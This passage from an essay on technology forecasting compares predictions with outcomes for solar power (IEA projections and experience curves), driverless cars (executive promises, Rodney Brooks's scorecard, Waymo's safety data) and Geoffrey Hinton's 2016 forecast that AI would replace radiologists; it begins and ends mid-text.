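This shows that people would have work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull wagons in 1960, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Nobody will pay a person more for a delivery than a machine would cost. If a machine makes ten deliveries an hour and costs $60 an hour, each delivery costs $6, so a person who makes five an hour can earn up to $30. If the machine's cost falls to $4 an hour, the same person can earn at most $2.

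The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will become both able to do nearly all human work and cheap enough to push wages below what people need. The 1964 signers thought this was already happening, and they were wrong. The past sixty years have not tested the same forecast made today about far more capable machines. If it is right, pay should fall in the affected occupations, perhaps well before unemployment rises.

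## Solar power, which arrived faster than forecast

Most of the forecasts described so far set the date too early. For about twenty years, people who forecast solar power usually set it too late, as some forecasters of AI capability have. They knew that panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, but they badly underestimated how many panels people would buy.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the best-known energy projections in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual solar installations fell steadily until 2035, when the world would add only 90 gigawatts (GW) of panels, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of a large nuclear reactor, though panels reach full capacity only in strong sunshine. The world added 664 GW in 2025, according to pv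 magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

### The experience curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, an aircraft engineer, showed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time a factory doubled the total number it had made. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law. Clas-Otto Wene, a Swedish professor of energy systems, applied it to solar panels in the IEA's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), so the agency had published the mechanism long before most of the projections that critics now quote. The formula is

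price = P₀ × X^(−E)

Here X is the total capacity of panels ever sold, in megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt). P₀ is the price when X was one megawatt, and E sets how steeply the price falls. For 1976 to 1992, Wene gave P₀ as $32 a watt and E as 0.29. Doubling X multiplies the price by 2^(−0.29), or about 0.82, so each doubling makes panels 18 per cent cheaper.

By 1992 manufacturers had sold 340 megawatts in all, and the formula gives a price of $5.90 a watt. Selling another 340 megawatts would double the total and cut the price to 5.90 × 0.82, or $4.84. The next doubling would take 680 megawatts and cut it to $3.97.

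The formula contains no dates, because how fast prices fall depends on how fast production grows. With data up to 1997, Wene's estimate of the price fall rose to 20 per cent for each doubling of total production. At that rate, prices fall by about 4 per cent a year if total production grows by 15 per cent a year, and by about 10 per cent a year if it grows by 40 per cent.

Wene separated the claim about the mechanism from the claim about timing. Wene estimated that panels would compete with fossil fuels at about $0.50 a watt, a price they would reach after about 200 GW of total production. Production would reach that total around 2025 at the growth rate of the time, 15 per cent a year, and around 2015 at twice that rate. Wene wrote that the curve "does not forecast when the technology will break-even", since governments could change the growth rate. The world passed 200 GW in 2015, and by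 then panels cost less than Wene's target.

Small errors in the curve could still have moved the break-even date by years. The data also fitted price falls of 18 or 22 per cent for each doubling, which put the break-even point at 600 GW or 150 GW respectively. At 15 per cent annual growth, reaching 600 GW would take ten years longer than reaching 150 GW. Van Sark calculated in *Accuracy of progress ratios* that production would have to grow by 21 to 42 per cent a year to meet the European industry's cost targets for 2013, 2020 and 2030.

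It is less certain that making more panels makes them cheaper. Nemet, in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, traced most of the fall in cost to bigger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon, and found that accumulated experience explained these only weakly. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, treat total production as a convenient measure that rises along with research and effort. They report that a simpler rule, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, has predicted past costs about as well as the rule based on total production. The two rules give the same answer when production grows at a steady rate, so it is hard to tell from past prices whether buying more panels earlier would have made them cheap sooner.

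Most technologies don't follow such a curve. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. To predict solar's falling price, a forecaster in 2000 had to judge that panels would keep getting cheaper, as computer chips had, rather than more expensive, as reactors had.

### The Outlook and the installations

The table compares projections from several editions of the Outlook with actual installations worldwide. The first projection comes from Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*, which Pulse Ghana also ran. The 2025 figures come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

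| Projection | Projected yearly installations | Actual yearly installations |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW, then levelling off and declining | About 75 GW in 2016 |
| 2018, main scenario | Declining to 90 GW by 2035 | 452 GW in 2023 |
| 2022, net zero by 2050 | Peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 664 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, two main scenarios | Average of 540 or 650 GW to 2035 | 595 GW in 2024, 664 GW in 2025 |

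Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the best-known chart of these forecasting errors and found that the projections had been too low every year since 2002. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new edition started from the latest installation figures, which were higher than before, and then held yearly installations roughly constant.

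The agency was much better at forecasting other things. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, who reviewed every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, wrote in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The researchers have a stake in the argument because their work favours a fully renewable energy system, but the installation figures don't depend on their views.

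These figures vary with the method of counting. Panels produce direct current and the grid carries alternating current, so a solar farm has a rating for each, and the direct-current rating is usually higher. China installed 378 GW in 2025 by the direct-current rating and 315 GW by the alternating-current rating. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* gives a world total slightly below the net-zero scenario's peak, while the 664 GW total is slightly above it. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* puts the agency's own count above 600 GW. By any of these counts, the world came close in 2025 to a level that the agency's most ambitious scenario did not reach until 2040.

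### Why people who knew the curve were still too low

The assumption of steady yearly installations did the most damage, because it also made the price falls calculated from the experience curve too small. At the end of 2015 the world had about 230 GW of panels. Adding 50 GW a year would have brought the total to 730 GW by the end of 2025, or 1.7 doublings, and at 20 per cent a doubling the price would have fallen by 31 per cent. The actual total was about 2,900 GW, or 3.7 doublings, which gives a fall of 56 per cent on the same curve. An analyst with exactly the right curve could therefore have forecast a 2025 price more than 50 per cent higher than that curve gives for the actual total.

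Forecasts of steady installations seemed reasonable partly because of how the scenarios treated subsidies. If a scenario counts only the policies that governments have already adopted, a subsidy due to expire in three years ends without a replacement. In practice, governments often renewed their support or introduced new support, and buyers needed less of it as panels got cheaper.

The end of a support scheme can cut installations. Chinese developers connected a record 111 GW in May 2025, just before the government changed how it paid for renewable power. China's industry association expects the country to add 180 to 240 GW in 2026, down from 315 GW. Mainly because of this decline, PVTIME's *612GW! SolarPower Europe forecasts new global PV additions for 2026* puts this year's world total below last year's, and GreenTech Lead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* calls it the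 first drop in more than two decades. The agency's assumption fits China in 2026 quite well, but for twenty years, whenever one country cut its support, growth in other countries more than made up for the lost installations.

Many modellers also left out most of the effect that installations have on cost, a problem Wene had warned about in 2000. A model that picks the cheapest option one year at a time will never choose a technology that is expensive now but would become cheap if people bought it. The technology then stays expensive, which seems to justify not choosing it.

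Other models did include the experience curve, but their builders limited its effect. In a model where cheaper panels increase sales and more sales make panels cheaper, solar power can expand faster than anyone could build it. To prevent this, modellers capped the growth of installations and set a minimum cost. Way and colleagues found that real costs had repeatedly fallen below these minimums, and they knew of no evidence for setting any such minimum.

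They also collected 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, but it cost about $20.

Fitting an S-curve to past installations would not have solved the problem. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low when only the early part of the curve is visible. The error can persist even 30 per cent of the way along the curve.

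Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Actual installations in 2024 were nearly five times as high. BloombergNEF, another research firm, forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021 and later raised this to between 160 and 209 GW.

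### The agency's defence

The agency tells its critics that the Outlook contains scenarios, not forecasts. Each shows what would follow from a stated set of policies. The journalist Simon Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes the three main scenarios in the newest edition. The current policies scenario includes only measures already in force or in law, which Evans thinks amounts to assuming that governments abandon all their other plans. The stated policies scenario adds firmly developed plans, and the net-zero scenario works backwards from a limit on global warming.

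This argument has some merit. If a government doubles its support for solar power after an edition comes out, that doesn't refute a projection that assumed it wouldn't. Wene's book also gives a good reason for caution. In one modelling exercise, the world's electricity system could follow either of two paths until the middle of the century, one with a great deal of solar power and one with almost none, and their total costs differed by about 0.1 per cent. An analyst could not predict from costs alone which path the world would take, because that depended on what governments and companies chose to support early on.

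But the defence doesn't cover the errors about cost. Way and colleagues found that even the agency's most optimistic cost projections, from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies, were consistently too high. The defence also doesn't explain why the errors were all in the same direction. Climate policy became stronger over most of this period, which could account for some of them, but an analyst who sees the same error every year for ten years can start to correct for it.

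Readers also use the Outlook as a forecast, and the agency has encouraged this. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the agency's description of the Outlook as "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". A minister deciding how many power lines to build needs to know what will probably happen, including which policies governments are likely to adopt.

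The agency publishes an actual forecast in a separate report on renewable energy. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives the latest figure, 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031. That is 600 GW a year if the period covers six full years and 720 GW if it covers five, so the agency again expects installations to stay near their present level. The criticism continues, and *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) reported in November on a new book about the agency's underestimates.

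### Forecasts built on the curve

Way and colleagues built their forecasts directly on Wright's law, without cost floors or limits on growth. They first tested the method, drawing on their own work and that of earlier researchers, by forecasting the costs of some 50 technologies up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at the time. Across roughly 6,000 such forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. A forecast made in 2010 with a simple version of Wright's law also came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than those of the agency or the other modellers.

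In these tests, the method used the number of panels that people later installed. It predicts the cost at a given level of production, so forecasting when costs will fall requires an assumption about how fast production will grow. Way and colleagues considered three scenarios. In the fast one, solar power keeps growing for about a decade at somewhat less than its long-run rate of 44 per cent a year, and fossil fuels are almost gone by 2050. In the slow one, fossil fuels are almost gone by about 2070, and in the third, they remain dominant.

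They estimated about an 80 per cent chance that the fast path would cost less than staying with fossil fuels. The expected saving was about $12 trillion with future costs discounted at 1.4 per cent a year, and about $5 trillion at 5 per cent. Neither figure includes the benefit of a cooler climate.

For the first four years, solar installations kept roughly to the fast path. Total capacity tripled between the start of 2022 and the start of 2026, growing about 32 per cent a year. If panels get 20 per cent cheaper each time capacity doubles, tripling it should have made them about 30 per cent cheaper. Panel prices fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024 alone, but Chinese manufacturers had built too much production capacity and were selling at a loss, so costs fell less than prices.

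Growth has since slowed. Yearly installations rose by 85 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025. *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), from the trade association SolarPower Europe, forecasts that growth in installations will resume in 2027 and that total capacity will reach 6,600 GW by 2030. Total capacity would then grow by about 18 per cent a year, well short of the fast path.

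The LUT researchers expect yearly installations to reach 1,000 GW before 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. They may be right, but after twenty years in which the highest forecast was usually the best one, forecasters may be tempted to extend the old growth rate indefinitely, as Forrester did with online shopping in 2000. Wagenvoort, who used the growth of 120 earlier technologies as a reference class, forecasts that solar panels will supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, compared with 2,778 in 2025. Wagenvoort gives a 90 per cent chance that the 2050 figure will be between 13,000 and 470,000.

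## Driverless cars

Between 2012 and 2019, while energy forecasters were underestimating solar panels, executives at technology and car companies were mistakenly promising driverless cars within a few years. By late 2026 one company, Waymo, was giving more than half a million rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain American cities.

### What the companies promised

| Who and when | Target year | Claim |
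|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | 2017 | Ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | About 2019 | Urmson's 11-year-old son will never need a driving licence |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | 2021 | Ford will mass-produce a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | 2021 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides |
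| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | 2025 | Private car ownership will all but end in major US cities |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | 2017 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls |
| General Motors, November 2017 | 2019 | The company will run a driverless ride service at scale in dense cities |
| Waymo, March 2018 | 2022 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars will be able to provide a million trips a day |
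| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | 2020 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road |

Google's self-driving car project became the company Waymo in 2016, and a robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Some of the forecasts were much harder to meet than others. Musk's forecast for 2017 required one car to complete one drive, while Zimmer's forecast for 2025 required tens of millions of people to give up their cars.

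In March 2019 the technology columnist Cringely (2019), in *prediction 4 self driving cars wont happen this year*, rejected Musk's schedule and expected legal liability to trouble the industry for years. As a precedent, Cringely cited a self-driving harvester that Caterpillar had working in the mid-1990s, which the company's lawyers would not let it sell.

### Rodney Brooks's dates

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published his own predictions with target dates, and he has scored them every New Year since. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also reprints a chart of 20 forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due, and by his count none had come true, even late. His count is strict because he does not consider a car driverless if remote staff sometimes help it.

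Most of Brooks's own predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a given year.

| Event | Brooks's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis that pick people up anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had a service much like this in San Francisco by 2024 |
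| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served 15 cities in October 2026 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, and by 2031 | No city has announced a ban |
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | The share was under 8.5 per cent in 2025 |

Brooks's biggest error was about San Francisco, where the service came eight years before his date of 2032. He acknowledges this but adds that it isn't what people expected in 2018, because humans still intervene. That is a reasonable point about the word "driverless", but it is also convenient for him, since passengers can already take the trip he had forecast.

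Brooks's other dated predictions suggest why he was so late. He expected cities to change their streets to suit the cars, with reserved freeway lanes, marked pick-up points and districts closed to human drivers. Almost none of that happened, and Waymo instead made its cars cope with ordinary streets.

A "no earlier than" prediction also counts as correct if the event never happens. Brooks scores his prediction about electric cars as correct, although he calls it wildly optimistic. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every event in the table would have been wrong only about the taxi services. The few predictions that also give a "by" date can be wrong if the event comes too late, and Brooks now thinks his 2031 deadline for a ban on human drivers is in grave danger of being missed.

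In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early. To be fair to his opponents, he counted services with remote staff. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo had reached 15 cities by October, so it would need to grow a little over threefold to reach 50, about as much as it grew in 2026. Brooks will probably still be right, since Waymo lists only 15 more cities as coming next, but the margin is smaller than he thought.

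He has also been too dismissive of Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that by December that car, the Cybercab, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and was about to start in Miami.

### The position in late 2026

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. That month Tesla had 34 cars in its whole Houston area.

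Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death (Nusca, *What California regulators want from Waymo*, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of these miles independently. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer for Waymo (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was an exception (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). Hughes, in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026), objected that crash data for robotaxis are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers,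 but both calculations found that Waymo crashes far less often.

The cars still depend on people. Brooks describes three groups: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the California regulator's figures on remote help. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the state, about four for every 100 rides, or about one every 200 miles. Brooks had reported a belief that cars needed help every few miles. The regulator's figures show much less frequent help, though they may leave out help that staff give while a car is moving.

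### From a demonstration to a service

A demonstration shows how a car usually performs, but a service must also handle rare events. If a car gets into trouble on one ride in 1,000, a company that gives journalists 20 rides has a 98 per cent chance of showing them nothing wrong. A fleet of these cars giving half a million rides a week would get into trouble about 500 times.

Cutting a driverless car's failure rate from one in 1,000 rides to one in 10,000 takes longer than cutting it from one in 100 to one in 1,000, because engineers have to find failures before they can fix them. After each tenfold improvement, they need about ten times as many rides to see the next failure.

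When Brin made his promise in 2012, Google's cars had driven about 300,000 miles with trained staff ready to take over. That distance is too short to prove much about safety. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo claims 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. If that is an 82 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026, or one every 264,000 miles. At that rate, a car no safer than an ordinary driver would have had about a one in three chance of covering Google's 300,000 miles without injuring anyone.

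Some failures appear only in large fleets. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across large parts of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked busy intersections.

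Roadworks have proved equally difficult. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents, changed its software and gradually returned from late July. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from freeways because several cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. California will lift its ban when the company shows its cars can respond safely to such hazards.

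Solving these problems in one city doesn't make a company ready to open in the next. In August 2026 Waymo was preparing to enter Germany, where it planned to start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes the later steps in Dallas, where the company opened to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August, but had not yet tested its driverless cars on the city's freeways. Waymo also needs permits, and California's approval for Sacramento and San Diego came only in mid-August.

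The cars are expensive too. Waymo's cars carry radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone aren't enough. Tesla relies on cameras, which cost less, and has taken years longer to remove its safety staff. Waymo had roughly 1,800 cars in August 2025, by an estimate that Brooks cites, though it had planned on 20,000 Jaguars for 2022. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though that division includes other businesses.

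The public may also demand a higher standard of safety than the statistical one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect them to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. With expectations that high, a single bad accident can end a company. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and California suspended the company's permits. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* treated the removal of robotaxis from the streets as a vindication of the sceptics. The sceptics were right about Cruise but wrong to generalise to all robotaxis, because Waymo was still operating in San Francisco and opened to everyone there that June.

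### How many miles show that a car is safer

Deaths are the hardest kind of crash to measure, because human drivers rarely kill anyone. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a robotaxi has the same death rate *r*, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To be 95 per cent confident that the robotaxi is safer, this chance has to be 5 per cent or less. That requires *rn* to be about 3, so

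n = 3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million) = 250 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles. They pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. No company that made a promise for 2020 or 2021 could have gathered this evidence in time.

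A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by driving 250 million miles without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two to about 525 million.

*Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo passed 300 million miles by late October 2026. At least two fatal crashes involved its cars in 2025, although in both cases someone else ran into the Waymo. Human drivers at the national rate would have had about 3.6 deaths over 300 million miles, with about a 30 per cent chance of two or fewer. A fair comparison would also allow for the slower city streets where Waymo mostly drives, and for who caused each crash. The data on deaths alone are therefore not enough to show that Waymo is safer. The injury figures are much stronger evidence, with about 185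 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. It would be surprising if a car that injured so few people killed as many as human drivers do.

### The promises one at a time

Brin was right about the mechanism, but his forecast was about three years early. The public could take driverless rides outside Phoenix from October 2020 and in San Francisco from 2022. Urmson's son would now be about 22, and in most of the country he would still need a licence to travel alone by car.

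General Motors' forecast was also about three years early, since Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. But Cruise never reached the scale General Motors had promised, and the company closed the service in December 2024. Ford never built its car, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the software. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox now carry passengers in vehicles without steering wheels, like the one Ford described.

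The coast-to-coast drive Musk predicted came about eight years late. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner reported finishing one without taking over, though he had to watch the road throughout. Waymo promised capacity for a million trips a day, but more than four years after its target date it provides half a million a week. That is about 71,000 a day, or 7 per cent of the promised capacity.

The mechanism behind Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was more doubtful. He expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into taxis, which would have avoided the cost of building a fleet. In January 2025 he conceded that many of those cars would need new computers, and Tesla has since built the Cybercab to serve as a taxi. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that private owners may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026 but won't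 be able to use them. In 2012, most people took "self-driving car" to mean a private car that could take its owner anywhere while the owner slept. That forecast remains open, with no credible date.

Zimmer's forecast about car ownership was wrong for 2025, when most households in every large American city except New York still owned a car. His mechanism was that rides would become cheap enough to replace ownership, which may still happen as remote staff and sensors become cheaper. Hubbard's analysis suggests another problem, the miles that robotaxis drive empty. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, so its cars drove almost two miles for every passenger-carrying mile. If robotaxis replaced private cars at that ratio, traffic in the cities Zimmer had in mind would nearly double.

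## The forecast that radiologists would be replaced

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now."

*Is the Singularity Near*, an essay on a website that teaches MRI, gives a fuller version of the statement. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, would do better than radiologists within five years because it would get much more experience. He added that it might take ten years.

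Hinton claimed that software would read images better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest, and implied that hospitals would then need few radiologists. His advice depended on both claims, and on the change coming soon enough to matter to someone starting out in medicine. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when he said this, thinks Hinton was qualified to predict what deep learning would do, but not to say how many doctors to train.

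Hinton has since revised the forecast several times.

| When | What Hinton said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | 2021 to 2026 |
| 2023 | It will match them in another 10 or 15 years | 2033 to 2038 |
| May 2025 | He was wrong on timing but not on direction | None |
| June 2026 | AI will eventually read nearly all scans | None |

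The 2023 revision comes from a radiology trainee's article in The New Republic. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports the 2025 verdict, which Hinton gave in an email to The New York Times. He wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most of the interpretation within a few years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he also admitted underestimating the time needed by a factor of about three, which would extend his forecast from five years to fifteen, or from 2021 to 2031.

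### Tests of AI against radiologists

For most of the decade, each AI product could do only a small part of a radiologist's reading, such as looking for lung nodules or broken ribs. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, says that a model for a single disease usually took two years to train because doctors had to label the images by hand. Hinton had expected software to surpass radiologists through experience, but it could learn little from unlabelled scans.

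In September 2026 DAMO Academy and a Chinese university hospital published DAMO RADAR, a model that learned from scans paired with doctors' existing reports. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recognises 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. The model and 26 radiologists each read CT scans from 300 patients, and the model did better than 23 of the radiologists, including all 15 junior doctors and eight of the 11 senior ones. In a hospital the doctors would also have had the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, so the test measured how well they read images, not how well they diagnose patients.

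The evidence for other kinds of scan is more mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies published up to April 2026, before DAMO RADAR came out. AI alone was very good at finding fractures and some chest problems, but weaker on subtle findings and poor-quality images. Giving AI to a human reader improved results more consistently, especially for less experienced readers. Eighteen of the 21 studies used past or one-off data, and none measured whether patients became healthier. The review also cites a survey of 535 earlier studies. Where that survey could compare results, software did 6 per cent worse on average, and 44 per cent worse at most, on data from outside the original source.

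General-purpose chatbots started well behind radiologists. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 50 difficult cases, each with one clear diagnosis. Radiologists scored 83 per cent, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. Within months, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 per cent on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Both models date from 2025, and scores rose so quickly that these results are a poor guide to models released since.

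Some test scores also overstate what a model can see. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that some systems answered questions about chest X-rays without using the X-ray. Comparisons with radiologists also depend on which radiologist is chosen. On 80 hard cases from the same study, the three radiologists who took part scored 81, 74 and 59 per cent, so a system that scored 70 would have outscored only one of them.

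Hinton's five-year date was clearly wrong. His ten-year date was nearly right for abdominal CT, where one model now reads scans better than most of the specialists it was tested against. Nobody has shown the same for the full range of images a radiologist handles.

### Products and their use

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Clearance allows a company to sell a device, but hospitals vary widely in what they use. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, and its radiology department has an AI team of 40. One of the team's tools measures the volume of a kidney instantly, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each examination. By contrast, the trainee who wrote in The New Republic in 2024 had one rudimentary AI package.

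Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that AI programs that flag possible problems can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every flag (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

Software that drafts a whole report from the images would come closer to what Hinton described. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes one such product from Aidoc, which the company tested on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. At the end of November 2026, Aidoc still called it "investigational".

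### Jobs, pay and the advice

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Their caseloads grew faster, by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised jobs, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. An earlier average of $520,000, which Gans quotes from the writer Deena Mousa, was 48 per cent above the 2015 figure. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so much of the increase was inflation.

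Hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to rise by 26 per cent over 30 years (Stempniak, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The Mayo Clinic has more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, but its growth has been far above the national rate.

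Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 imaging workers. These are the technologists who operate the scanners, whereas Hinton's forecast was about radiologists.

Training a radiologist takes ten or eleven years after college, so someone who entered medical school in 2016 is finishing about now, during a shortage. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice and stopped admitting doctors to the final five years of that training, there would have been no new radiologists from about 2021. Assuming a 35-year career, the workforce would now be missing five years of graduates, or a seventh of its radiologists. The New Republic's writer knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of the forecasts.

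The advice to stop training radiologists was bad even if their replacement is only delayed. By the dates Hinton gave in 2023, a student who ignored it would have at least seven years of well-paid work before software caught up. Those dates are much less reassuring for a student who starts in 2026 and will finish in about 2036. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues for training people anyway, because nobody can safely hand over a task without knowing enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

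### Why the jobs did not go

In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton called the forecast a "bad prediction" and attributed it partly to not knowing what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a position that consisted only of reading scans.

Most radiologists also supervise examinations, advise other doctors, teach, and decide which scan a patient needs, and some carry out procedures. By Mousa's account, diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, which limits how much labour better reading software can save. In the Chinese tests, AI help cut reading time by 30.7 per cent. The table applies that figure to 100 hours of a radiologist's work, assuming the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans.

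| | Reading | Other work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33 | 67 | 100 |
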